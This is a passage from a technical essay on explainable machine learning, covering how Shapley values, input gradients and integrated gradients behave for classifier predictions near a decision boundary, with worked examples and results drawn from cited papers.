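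### Averaging over data does not remove the jump

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that the jump remains even with a background dataset. Such a dataset would solve the problem of the tied baseline, since few of its rows are likely to tie exactly. The paper derives separate Shapley formulas for the log-odds, probability and yes-or-no decision of a model with two independent, normally distributed features.

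Let c1 and c2 be the features' contributions to the log-odds, measured from their averages, and let s1 and s2 be the standard deviations of these contributions. If the log-odds are zero on average and the cut-off is also zero, the first feature's score for the decision is

φ1 = ½ [Φ(c1/s2) − ½] + ½ [D − Φ(c2/s1)]

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and D is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The first bracket is how much knowing feature 1 alone raises the chance of a yes above one half. The second is how much knowing feature 1 raises that chance when feature 2 is already known. D is the only part of the formula that jumps, so each feature's score changes by exactly one half at the cut-off.

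In the running example, suppose x1 and x2 each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the background data. Their contributions are 2 and −1.9, with standard deviations of 2 and 1.9. The formula gives (0.59, −0.09) when x1 is 1 and (0.08, −0.58) when x1 is 0.94. There is no longer a tie to resolve, but x1 still dominates on one side of the boundary and x2 on the other. The explanations for two loan applicants with almost identical finances could differ in the same way if one just passed and the other just failed.

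Kumar and Chandran also simulated a million inputs to see how often the three targets disagree. With log-odds of zero on average and contributions with standard deviations of 2 and 1, they found:

| Targets compared | Inputs with a disagreement about sign | Inputs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Probability and decision | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| Log-odds and decision | 21.6% | 7.0% |

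These figures cover all inputs, not just those near the cut-off. They depend heavily on how much the features vary. With very small variation, the log-odds and the probability almost always agreed. With very large variation, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the probability almost always agreed with the decision.

Variation matters because the decision-level score measures how far a feature settles the outcome. Suppose two features each contribute 0.1 to the log-odds, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has one of only 0.05. Knowing the first contribution makes a yes nearly certain, since the second feature is unlikely to lower the log-odds by as much as 0.1. Knowing only the second reveals almost nothing, because the first feature could easily outweigh it. The formula therefore gives the first feature a score of 0.48 and the second 0.02, even though their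 log-odds attributions are equal.

Kumar and Chandran conclude that the target of an attribution should depend on how the model is used. A bank should explain the decision if it uses the model to accept or reject applications, and the probability if it uses the model to estimate expected losses. This is sensible, but a list of attributions computed for the decision can still explain it poorly.

### What one number per feature leaves out

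Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make the case both for and against the decision as a target. Their first example is a system with three features, each equal to 1 and each with a baseline of 0. It computes the score

A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

and says yes if the score is at least 1. The Shapley values for the score are (6, 6, 10), so A3 looks most important. But A3 only adds to the score when A1 or A2 is present, and either of these is already enough for a yes. A3 never affects the decision, and the decision's Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5, 0), correctly give it nothing.

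Their other examples show a problem with the decision-level values, which are (0.5, 0.5, 0) in all three systems even though removing features affects each decision differently. In the first example, the decision changes only if both A1 and A2 are removed. If the score is A1·A2, removing either one is enough. In the third system, removing A3 alone changes the decision, although its value is 0. A3 turns a no into a yes in some orderings and a yes into a no in others, and the two effects cancel in the average.

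The same thing happened with a model of default risk that Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained on data from Lending Club, a lending platform. Their simulated lender refused any applicant whose estimated probability of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the annual income to change. SHAP gave each a score of 0.5 for the decision, and replacing either with its average value would have been enough for approval. When they lowered the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, approval required changing both, but the scores were still 0.5 each.

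Decision-level Shapley values can therefore change a lot after a tiny change in the input, and they can miss a complete change in the applicant's options. Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations. Each is a set of features that changes the decision when they are replaced by default values, and every feature in the set is needed for that change. At the original cut-off, the applicant above has two such sets, one containing only the amount and the other only the income. At the stricter cut-off, there is a single set containing both. When all twelve of the model's features were free to change, this applicant had fifteen counterfactual explanations. Another refused applicant, with the same most important features according to SHAP, had six, and the two applicants shared only one. Fifteen sets are harder to read than twelve numbers, but an applicant can see from them which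 changes would have been enough. Like SHAP values, they depend on the choice of default values.

### Equal decisions, unrelated gradients

A classifier's decisions barely limit the gradient of the score that gradient methods explain, as Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. For any two-class classifier and any unrelated function g that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that makes the same decision on every input, and whose score has the same gradient as g everywhere except in a band around the decision boundary. The band can be made as narrow as one likes.

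The proof constructs the second classifier's score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other:

1. Divide the input space into regions within which the first classifier's decision is constant.
2. In each region where the score should be positive, add a constant to g that makes it positive throughout. In each of the others, subtract a constant that makes it negative throughout. Constants have no slope, so the gradient is still that of g.
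3. The score now jumps at the boundary. To remove the jump, multiply it inside the band by a factor that falls from 1 at the band's edge to 0 at the boundary, in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

The printed theorem reads as if one classifier worked for bands of every width, but the construction gives a different classifier for each width.

For the running example, let g be sin(x3). The new score is sin(x3) + 1.1 where A wins, which is always positive, and sin(x3) − 1.1 where B wins, which is always negative. The input (1, 1, 1) is 0.036 from the boundary, so it lies outside a band that extends 0.01 to either side. The score's gradient at this input is (0, 0, 0.54), so a gradient explanation would attribute the score entirely to x3, the one feature that has no effect on any of this classifier's decisions.

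On the boundary itself, decisions do constrain the gradient's direction, though not its length. The score is zero all along the boundary, so it has no slope in any direction that stays on the boundary. Where the boundary is smooth and the score has a nonzero gradient, the gradient must therefore lie along the boundary normal and point towards the side where the score is positive. This doesn't hold at a corner, which has no single normal, or where the gradient is zero. For example, the cube of the running example's margin gives the same decisions as the margin but has a gradient of zero at every tied input. The constraint also applies only to the margin's gradient, since a single logit can contain any term that the other logit shares.

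The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't establish what training produces. Models with identical predictions have equal accuracy, but their losses can differ because the usual training loss also depends on the probabilities. Black and colleagues' suggestion that such models are likely to have similar losses therefore doesn't follow. The sin(x3) classifier's confidence depends only on x3, so it would have a high loss on most data, and training would normally avoid it.

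Experiments by Black and colleagues give some evidence that the problem also occurs in practice. They retrained networks on seven datasets, changing only the random seed or leaving out one training example, and compared the input gradients. On a German credit dataset, two networks with different seeds shared fewer than two of their five top features on average. These networks often disagreed about the decision too, so they don't clearly show that networks can make the same decisions with different gradients. The results on a dataset of brain recordings come closer to showing this. All 24 networks in a comparison agreed on about 94% of the test inputs, yet two networks shared only 12% of their top five features on average. The recordings have 178 features, many of which may carry similar information, so some disagreement about the top five is unsurprising. As a remedy, Black and colleagues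 combine several retrained networks and let the combination abstain when the networks disagree.

Baehrens and colleagues make the explanation depend only on the classifier's decisions. For classifiers that output only a label, they build a smooth substitute that estimates the probability of a class at an input from the share of nearby data points to which the classifier gives that label, with closer points counting for more. They then take the gradient of this estimate. Two classifiers that assign all the same labels get the same explanation, which rules out the sin(x3) trick. But the user has to decide how far "nearby" extends. In one test, the narrow setting that best matched the classifier's labels gave zero gradients inside each class's region. A wider setting gave gradients that pointed usefully towards the other class, but an even wider one made some of them point the wrong way.

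### Does a score show how close the decision was?

A common reason to prefer a score is that it shows how close the decision was, which a yes or no does not. The running example supports this at first. If x2 were 0.1 instead of 1, A would win by 1.81. With ties counted as B, the decision's attribution would still be (1, 0, 0), as in the near tie. The margin's attribution would be (2, −0.19, 0) instead of (2, −1.9, 0), so only the margin's attribution shows that x2 almost made A lose in the near tie.

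But the size of a score does not reliably measure closeness to the boundary, as multiplying the model's coefficients by ten showed. The sin(x3) classifier also has a score of 1.94 at (1, 1, 1), compared with the original margin of 0.1, although the boundary is just as near. If both numbers are log-odds, the probability of A is 0.87 instead of 0.525.

The margin is still the better target for most explanations of a near tie, because its attribution changes gradually and shows the opposing contributions at their full size. Closeness needs a separate measurement, such as the distance to the boundary or a probability checked against real outcomes.

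A decision-level attribution can also include a measure of closeness. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, object to earlier methods that give a set of features a value of 1 if fixing them guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. Under this scoring, two sets that fail to guarantee the decision both get 0, even if one rules out many more of the inputs that would change it. Their method therefore counts the decision-changing inputs that each set rules out, considering only those that change no more features than necessary.

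Their example is a small classifier with three features, where fixing any two guarantees the decision. The all-or-nothing rule gives each feature one third of the credit. However, the decision changes for one input that differs in features 1 and 2, four that differ in features 1 and 3, and two that differ in features 2 and 3. Under the new rule, the features' shares of the total are 36%, 21% and 43%. The new rule uses more information than a yes or no and needs no logits, but it counts how many features have to change, not how far they have to move. In the running example, it would treat an input where x1 has fallen to 0 the same as one where x1 has fallen to 0.94, although only the second shows that the decision was close.

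## Do input gradients become better or worse explanations close to the boundary?

In the running example, the margin's gradient is (2, −1.9, 0) at every input, so it explains a near tie and a clear win equally well. A neural network's gradient varies between inputs, and researchers disagree about whether it becomes more useful near the boundary. Some think it does, because it describes the boundary the input might cross. Others think that boundaries are often so irregular that neighbouring inputs get unrelated explanations.

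### The boundary normal as an explanation

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta give the main argument that input gradients become better explanations close to the boundary in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. They want to know which features a classifier uses to place an input on one side of the boundary. For a linear classifier, they regard the boundary normal as the only faithful explanation. Other directions may also raise the winning class's score, but they don't describe where the boundary lies. In the running example, lowering x1 alone reaches the boundary after a step of 0.05, while moving along the normal reaches it after only 0.036.

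This is a choice about what to explain, which an experiment could not confirm. It suits a reader who wants to know what would change the decision, but is less suited to one who wants to know how the score built up from a baseline.

The difficulty arises in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. At a given input, each unit is either on or off. The points where units switch divide the input space into flat-sided regions. Within each region the network is linear, so its gradient is constant, but the gradient can jump where two regions meet. The decision boundary is also made of flat pieces.

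A single ReLU is enough to show this. Suppose a classifier with two features has the margin

m = max(x1, x2) − 1

and predicts A when m is positive, which happens when either feature exceeds 1. The network can compute the maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). It has two regions, which meet along the line x1 = x2. The gradient is (1, 0) where x1 is larger and (0, 1) where x2 is larger. The boundary has two straight arms, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, which meet in a corner at (1, 1).

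If an input's region contains a piece of the boundary, the margin's gradient is normal to that piece. If it doesn't, the gradient may be normal to nothing real. To see this, change the margin to

m = max(x1, x2, x1 + 3x2 − 20) − 1

The new term is at most −16 when both features are 1 or less, so the boundary doesn't move. But at (8, 8) the new term is the largest, and the gradient is (1, 3). That gradient is normal to the line x1 + 3x2 = 21, and A wins everywhere on this line. In a gradient explanation, x2 would be three times as important as x1, yet A would still win if x2 fell to zero. The nearest boundary point is (1, 1), which is 7 lower in both features.

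*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) describes the gradient in such a region as normal to an extension of a nearby boundary. Even that doesn't hold here, because neither arm of the boundary has a normal in the direction (1, 3).

Real networks seem to have this problem often. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues note in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) that the distance to the boundary would be easy to compute if the network were linear all the way there in every direction, but that this condition is "typically violated in practice". Wang, Fredrikson and Datta cite adversarial attacks as further evidence. An attack that takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, usually beats one that takes a single large step. If the first gradient always pointed straight at the nearest boundary, recomputing it would help little.

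However, *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) searched the linear regions around 1,000 test points and found that a single region can contain several predicted classes. This finding contradicted an earlier conjecture that two points in the same region rarely get different predictions. It is compatible with Etmann and colleagues' remark, because a long, thin region can reach the boundary in one direction and end almost immediately in another.

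### What Proposition 1 guarantees

If the gradient is unreliable because it changes on the way to the boundary, then a shorter way should leave less room for change. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta make this precise in their Proposition 1. It assumes that the gradient, g, is locally robust: within some radius of the input x, it changes by at most a constant λ times the distance moved. For every point x′ within that radius,

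‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖

Now let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary, and suppose it lies within the radius. The gradient at x′ is the normal, n, so

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

The gap between the gradient and the normal is therefore at most λ times the distance to the boundary. For a fixed λ, this bound shrinks to zero as the input approaches the boundary.

The second inequality is the first with a particular choice of x′, so it follows directly from the assumption. That assumption is also strong for a ReLU network, whose gradient jumps between regions. In the max example at (1.02, 1.00), the other region begins only 0.014 away, and the gradient there differs by √2, or 1.41, so λ must be at least 100. The decision boundary is 0.02 away, so the proposition's upper limit on the gap is at least 100 × 0.02 = 2. This limit is uninformative because no two gradients in this model differ by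 more than 1.41.

The input (1.02, 0.20) is also 0.02 from the boundary, but its region extends well beyond the input on all sides, so λ can be zero and the gradient equals the normal. The proposition's bound can also be loose. At (5.02, 0.20), 4.02 from the boundary, it allows a gap of at least 1.67, although the gradient still equals the normal.

A second complication is that Wang, Fredrikson and Datta's methods differentiate only the winning class's logit, while only the margin's gradient has to be normal to the boundary. In the running example, logit A's gradient is (3, 1, 2) at both the input and the boundary, at an angle of 67 degrees to the normal. Comparing the two gradients would therefore show no gap, even though neither is normal to the boundary. The problem disappears if a two-class model has a single score or if the user differentiates the margin instead.

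### Two methods that start from the boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta propose two attribution methods for networks whose gradients are not locally robust. Both methods first search for x′, the nearest input with a different label. Wang et al. approximate x′ by running three kinds of adversarial attack and keeping the closest result.

The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the winning class's logit, taken at x′ instead of x. Boundary-based integrated gradients is ordinary integrated gradients with x′ as the baseline. The straight path from x′ to x usually crosses several linear regions, so the method averages their gradients, weighting each by the length of the path inside its region.

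They used the first method to test their theory, measuring the distance between the gradient at each image and the gradient at its boundary point. They tested ordinary ResNet-50 image networks and versions trained to resist adversarial attacks. The test used correctly classified images, 5,000 from CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) and 1,500 from ImageNet.

| Images | Measure | Ordinary network | Robust network |
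|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gap between the two gradients | 59.9 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average distance to the boundary | 0.120 | 1.096 |
| ImageNet | Gap between the two gradients | 8.48 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | Average distance to the boundary | 0.548 | 2.617 |

The gap is about 50 times smaller in the robust network for CIFAR-10 and 20 times smaller for ImageNet. This fits the paper's claim that robust training aligns gradients and boundaries. But the images were also roughly five to nine times farther from the boundary in the robust networks, so their gap should have been larger if nearness mattered most. How much the gradient changes on the way to the boundary apparently matters far more than the distance.

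The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The gap is the distance between two vectors, so dividing every logit by ten would divide the gap by ten without changing any gradient's direction. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore come from smaller gradients in the robust networks. The search also found a label change for only 72% of the ImageNet images in the ordinary network and 74% in the robust one. For the rest, the method used the last point that the first attack had reached. Finally, the results compare different networks. A direct test of nearness would compare nearly tied predictions with clear ones in the same network.

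They also tested whether boundary gradients make better explanations. ImageNet supplies boxes that people have drawn around the objects, and one of the paper's measures is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box:

| Method | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 47% | 60% |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 47% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline | 50% | 65% |
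| Input gradient averaged over noisy copies | 55% | 62% |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 54% | 74% |

Taking the plain gradient at the boundary instead of at the input made no difference, which weakens the case that the normal to the nearest piece of boundary is the best explanation. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta conclude that a single piece may not capture all the relevant features, and that averaging over several is better. Their integrated method scores best on most measures. In the ordinary network, its biggest advantage was in the share of attribution inside the box that was positive (87%, against about 50% for most other methods), but they suggest that the choice of baseline may explain part of this.

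Within the ordinary network, images with a smaller gap also tended to have more of their positive gradient inside the box, with a correlation of 0.46. However, the box marks where a person sees the object, so this measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

*AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared boundary-based integrated gradients with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using tests that depend on the network's output instead of boxes. The insertion test adds pixels back in order of their attribution, and a method scores higher if the output rises quickly. On ResNet-50, boundary-based integrated gradients scored 0.227, compared with 0.114 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.256 for the plain input gradient. The deletion test removes pixels instead, and lower scores are better. The boundary-based method scored 0.042, compared with 0.025 for ordinary integrated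 gradients and 0.048 for the plain gradient. Both tests ranked the three methods in the same order on two other networks. The boundary baseline improved integrated gradients on insertion but made them worse on deletion, and it had no consistent advantage over the plain input gradient.

### Complex boundaries and neighbouring explanations

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues argue in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2024) that input gradients become worse explanations close to a complex boundary. They imagine two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same predicted diagnosis. The boundary near them is crooked, so the gradient ranks cholesterol first for one patient and sodium first for the other, which makes one patient's explanation a poor guide to the other's. With a smoother boundary, the same feature would rank first for both.

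Their method, GPEC (Gaussian process explanation uncertainty), attaches an uncertainty to each feature's attribution. It works with any attribution method, and has five steps:

1. Sample points on the decision boundary.
2. Measure the geodesic distance between each pair of these points, which is the length of the shortest route that never leaves the boundary.
3. Turn each distance d into a similarity, e^(−λd), where λ is now a setting that controls how fast similarity falls.
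4. For any two inputs, average the similarities over all pairs of boundary points, giving most weight to the points near each input. This average is the kernel, which stands for how much one input's explanation should reveal about the other's.
5. Use the kernel in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unknown values from known ones and gives a variance for each estimate. The variance is the uncertainty.

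The max example shows why geodesic distance reflects the boundary's complexity. The boundary points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart in a straight line but 2 apart along the boundary, which turns a corner between them. With λ set to 1, their similarity is 0.14, whereas it would be 0.24 if a straight boundary joined them. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat part of the boundary always lowers the kernel similarity. The method then treats fewer neighbouring explanations as informative, so the uncertainty rises.

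To test GPEC, they trained models with increasing regularisation, which penalises complexity. For the tabular datasets they used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and raised the penalty on extra leaves. The average uncertainty fell each time:

| Dataset | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2.665 | 1.747 | 0.250 |
| Census | 1.573 | 1.177 | 1.158 |
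| Online Shoppers | 0.209 | 0.123 | 0.092 |

On CIFAR-10, where they penalised a neural network's weights, it hardly moved, going from 0.029 to 0.028.

The German Credit test shows that GPEC tracks the complexity of a model, which is what Hill and colleagues set out to check. The large fall in uncertainty doesn't show that the explanations became more accurate or more alike. The kernel relies on what they call an "a priori assumption" that a complex boundary makes explanations less similar, so the uncertainty was bound to fall once regularisation had simplified the boundary.

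GPEC's formula for the variance contains the kernel and the noise in each attribution, but not the attributions themselves. The noise is zero for a deterministic explainer, so GPEC would report the same uncertainty for a method that gave every input the same attributions as for one whose attributions changed completely from one input to the next. Validating GPEC would require measuring how much neighbouring explanations differ and checking whether it had predicted those differences.

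The same experiments provide more independent evidence from BayesSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates its own sampling error and uses no information about the boundary. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its uncertainty fell from 0.025 to 0.008 as the penalty on a network's weights rose. Hill and colleagues suggest that regularisation made the explanations themselves more stable. On German Credit, however, the uncertainty barely changed, going from 0.019 to 0.018. These results don't concern gradients directly, because the tests used SHAP explanations. A decision tree also has no useful gradient, because its output changes in steps.

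In GPEC, too, being close to the boundary isn't enough to make an explanation highly uncertain. One test model has the artificial boundary x2 = 2cos(10/x1), which oscillates faster and faster as x1 approaches zero but is almost flat for large x1. The uncertainty was highest for x1 between −4 and 4, where the boundary oscillates. An input just as close to the flat part can get a much lower uncertainty.

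### Are near ties unlike the training data?

Zhu and colleagues give a different reason for doubt. They say that training data generally lie far from decision boundaries, so samples close to one are likely to be more sensitive and out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Training does little to control a network's behaviour where there are no data, so the gradient there could be almost arbitrary. They use this in their introduction to motivate their method and don't test it.

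Whether data lie far from the boundary depends on how one measures distance. In Wang, Fredrikson and Datta's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average distance was 0.12, equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 colour values by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, normal photographs lie very close to the boundary, so closeness alone can't identify an unusual one.

*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) treats closeness to the boundary and local support, the presence of similar data nearby, as separate quantities. It warns that crossing a nearby boundary may lead into a region with little support. A real loan applicant near the boundary may resemble hundreds of others in the training data, while the artificial point x′ that an adversarial search finds on the boundary may resemble none of them. The out-of-distribution argument is therefore a stronger objection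 to the boundary-based saliency map, which uses the gradient at x′, than to the gradient at a real input near the boundary.

### Nearness and shape

Both arguments rely on assumptions about shape. Proposition 1 requires the gradient to change slowly between the input and the boundary, and the example of the two patients requires a crooked boundary. In the max example, we can vary shape and distance from the boundary separately.

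At (1.02, 1.00) the classifier predicts A with a margin of 0.02, and the gradient is (1, 0). At (1.00, 1.02), a step of 0.028 away, the prediction and margin are the same, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the top feature has switched. This switch isn't specific to points near the boundary, because it also happens between (5.02, 5.00) and (5.00, 5.02), where the margin is 4.02.

| Input | Distance to the boundary | Distance to the line x1 = x2 | Does a step of 0.03 switch the top feature? |
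|---|---|---|---|
| (1.02, 1.00) | 0.02 | 0.014 | Yes, in some directions |
| (1.02, 0.20) | 0.02 | 0.58 | No |
| (5.02, 5.00) | 5.67 | 0.014 | Yes, in some directions |
| (5.02, 0.20) | 4.02 | 3.41 | No |

Whether the gradient changes depends only on the distance to the line where the two linear regions meet. At (1.02, 0.20), where the nearby decision boundary is straight, the gradient stays the same even if a step crosses the boundary and changes the predicted class.

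Distance from the boundary affects how well the gradient explains the decision. At (1.02, 1.00), the shortest route to the boundary lowers only x1, by 0.02, so the gradient (1, 0) is right to credit x1 alone. At (1.00, 1.02), the shortest route lowers only x2, so (0, 1) is also right. The two explanations differ because the shortest routes differ. At (5.02, 5.00), the shortest route lowers both features by about 4, so giving all the credit to x1 is misleading. Gradients are therefore unstable both near the corner and far out along the line x1 = x2, but only those near the corner are faithful to the decision.

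Input gradients therefore become better explanations close to the boundary if the input's linear region reaches the nearest piece of boundary, or if the gradient changes little between the input and that piece. The gradient of the margin then points along the normal, and nearby inputs on the same flat piece get the same explanation. The explanations don't improve, and may change abruptly, if the boundary has corners or folds at about the same scale as the input's distance from it.

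Even a linear classifier can have corners in its decision boundary. With the three logits x1, x2 and 1, it predicts the third class when both features are below 1, and its margin there is 1 − max(x1, x2). When three classes nearly tie, the predicted class's region usually has a corner nearby, where the runner-up changes. A two-class linear model like the running example has no corners.

In trained networks, folds may be more common near the boundary than elsewhere. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) found that late in training, linear regions were much denser near the decision boundary than away from it. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that the number of regions near the training data drops late in training, as resistance to adversarial attacks rises. If regions migrate from the data to the boundary, the gradient can change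 in more places near a tie. But the number of regions doesn't determine how much the gradient changes. A hundred folds can form a smooth curve if each turns the gradient slightly, while the single fold in the max example turns it by 90 degrees.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), however, trained a small model to separate two half-moon-shaped clusters. The model was almost flat everywhere except at the boundary, where its gradients were large. In such a model, only inputs near the boundary have a sizeable gradient to interpret. Softmax alone would produce some of this contrast if the gradients were those of a probability.

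*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think that the function's shape matters more than the input's distance from the boundary. It proves that gradients are informative about linear functions, because the gradient and the output at one point determine the whole function. It also proves that gradients are not informative, at any input, about functions that look linear from a distance but may contain tiny, steep wiggles.

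A wiggle of this kind can make the gradient a poor explanation in the running example. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x3) to the margin changes it by at most 0.001 and moves the boundary by less than 0.0004, so almost every decision stays the same. But the gradient at (1, 1, 1) becomes (2, −1.9, −9.5), which makes x3 the top feature. Raising x3 by 0.0003 changes its entry from −9.5 to 9.9. Moving to the boundary does not help, because the boundary has the wiggles too. The gradient there is exactly normal to the boundary, the property Wang, Fredrikson and Datta want, but it still describes a wiggle that hardly ever affects a decision.

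Recent evidence on actual near ties is mixed and mostly concerns SHAP rather than gradients. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) found wider ranges of attributions at smaller margins in random forests, but Hwang and colleagues found that attributions for confident predictions can vary as much as those for uncertain ones. The gradient experiments by Wang, Fredrikson and Datta date from 2021 and cover only ResNet-50 networks.

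Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input is one remedy for folds and wiggles. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta show that this brings the gradients at the input and at the boundary closer together. They prove it for a single ReLU unit and find the same trend on ResNet-50 as the noise increases. In the running example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost completely removes the effect of the sine term. In the max example, the same noise changes the gradients at (1.02, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.02) from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.56, 0.44) and (0.44, 0.56). The top feature still switches, but the scores now show that the two features matter about equally.

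The averaged gradient describes a neighbourhood rather than a single input, and near a tie that neighbourhood extends across the boundary. In the running example, B would win for about 36% of the noisy copies. This does no harm in a linear model, because the gradient is the same on both sides. But if the model behaves differently on B's side, the explanation of A's narrow win would partly describe inputs where A loses.

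## Why can a small change of baseline reverse the explanation of a near tie?

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so when it is applied to the margin, the scores add up to the input's margin minus the baseline's. If both margins are close to zero, so is the total, even if individual scores are large. A small change to the baseline can then reverse the total's sign, and often changes the top feature as well.

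### Large scores with a tiny total

With a zero baseline, the running example's attribution is (2, −1.9, 0), which sums to 0.1. The cancellation ratio measures how much the scores in an attribution cancel out. It is the sum of the scores' absolute values divided by the absolute value of their sum. Here, the ratio is 3.9/0.1 = 39. Logit A's attribution, (3, 1, 2), has a ratio of 1, the lowest possible value, because all its scores have the same sign.

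A high ratio makes percentages hard to interpret. Dividing each attribution by A's lead gives 2,000% for x1 and −1,900% for x2. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values instead gives 51% and −49%, which are easier to read but hide how small the lead is.

A small margin at the input does not guarantee that attributions cancel, because cancellation also depends on the baseline. Suppose a different model has the margin 2x1 + 1.1x2 − 3, which is also 0.1 when both features are 1. At the zero baseline B leads by 3, so the attribution is (2, 1.1), which sums to 3.1. Nothing cancels, because both features move the margin away from B and together overcome its lead.

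### Moving the baseline by 0.1

Now move the running example's baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0, 0). Feature x1 travels a distance of 0.9 instead of 1, so its score falls from 2 to 1.8. The attribution becomes

(1.8, −1.9, 0), which sums to −0.1.

The top feature is now x2, which counts against A, and the total is negative, although A still wins by 0.1. Both percentages change sign, x1 from 2,000% to −1,800% and x2 from −1,900% to 1,900%. The model is linear, so an irregularity in it cannot have caused the reversal.

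A already leads by 0.2 at the new baseline, and by only 0.1 at the input. The new list of scores correctly explains why A's lead shrank, but it doesn't explain why A won.

By completeness, the total is negative exactly when the baseline's margin is larger than the input's. This holds for nonlinear models too. For a linear model whose margin has the gradient w, moving the baseline by δ changes the total by −w·δ. The shortest move that brings the total to zero is therefore along w, and its length is

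|total| / ‖w‖

In the running example, this distance is 0.1/2.76 = 0.036, and moving the baseline any farther in that direction makes the total negative. If x2 were 0.1 instead of 1, A's margin would be 1.81 and the baseline would have to move 0.66 to bring the total to zero.

If only two scores are nonzero and they have opposite signs, the one with the larger magnitude determines the sign of the total, so the sign and the top feature change together. With more features, the sign can change while the top feature stays the same. If the scores are (2, −1, −0.9), lowering the first to 1.8 makes the total negative, but the first score still has the largest magnitude.

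A shift of this size could easily come from preprocessing. Suppose the average value of x1 in the data is 0.1 and the averages of the other features are zero. One engineer trains on the raw data and uses an all-zero baseline. Another subtracts each feature's average first, trains a model that makes the same predictions, and also uses an all-zero baseline. The second engineer's baseline is (0.1, 0, 0) in the original units, so the two engineers get totals with opposite signs for the same input.

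However, the scores themselves are not especially sensitive to the baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which looks for suitable baselines in medicine, derives a bound on how much integrated gradients can change when the baseline moves slightly. The running example is consistent with this, since the shift changed only one score, by 10%, and would have done the same for a clear win. In the near tie, the opposing scores differ by only 5%, so a 10% change in one of them is enough to reverse their order.

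### The nearest tie as the baseline

Another option is to start from the nearest input at which the model is undecided. Boundary-based integrated gradients does this, and for a linear model the result has a simple formula. The nearest tied input, b, is reached by moving from x along the boundary normal until the margin, m, is used up:

x − b = m·w / ‖w‖²

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's displacement by its gradient, so feature i gets

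w_i (x_i − b_i) = m·w_i² / ‖w‖²

In the running example, ‖w‖² is 7.61 and the attribution is (0.053, 0.047, 0), which sums to 0.1. Squares can't be negative, so no attributions cancel and the ratio is 1. But x2, which reduced A's lead by 1.9 with a zero baseline, now appears to support A almost as strongly as x1 does.

Both results are correct because they are based on different comparisons. Having x2 at 1 hurts A compared with an input where x2 is absent, but helps A compared with the nearest tie, where x2 is slightly higher, at 1.025. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which comparison the attribution is based on.

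The nearest-tie attribution also depends on the input only through the size of the lead. Each feature's share of that lead is w_i²/‖w‖², so in the running example every input gets the same shares, 53% and 47%. If x2 were 0.1, it would be credited with 0.86 of A's 1.81 lead, although a zero baseline would give it −0.19.

The shares also depend on the units. Recording x1 in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its values by 10 and divides its coefficient by 10. The predictions and the zero-baseline attribution stay the same, but the nearest tie is now a different point, and the attribution measured from it changes to (0.001, 0.099, 0), with nearly all the credit going to x2. This matters less for image pixels, which share a unit. For a table that mixes ages with incomes, the user has to choose a scale first.

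### Other points on the boundary

Requiring the baseline to be a tie does not settle the matter, because the boundary contains infinitely many points. The zero baseline is one of them:

| Baseline | Margin at the baseline | Attribution of the margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (2, −1.9, 0) | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | (1.8, −1.9, 0) | −0.1 |
| (0.974, 1.025, 1), the nearest tie | 0 | (0.053, 0.047, 0) | 0.1 |
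| (0.95, 1, 1) | 0 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
| (1, 1.053, 1) | 0 | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 |

Depending on which tie the user picks, x2 can be strongly against A, irrelevant, or the only reason that A won.

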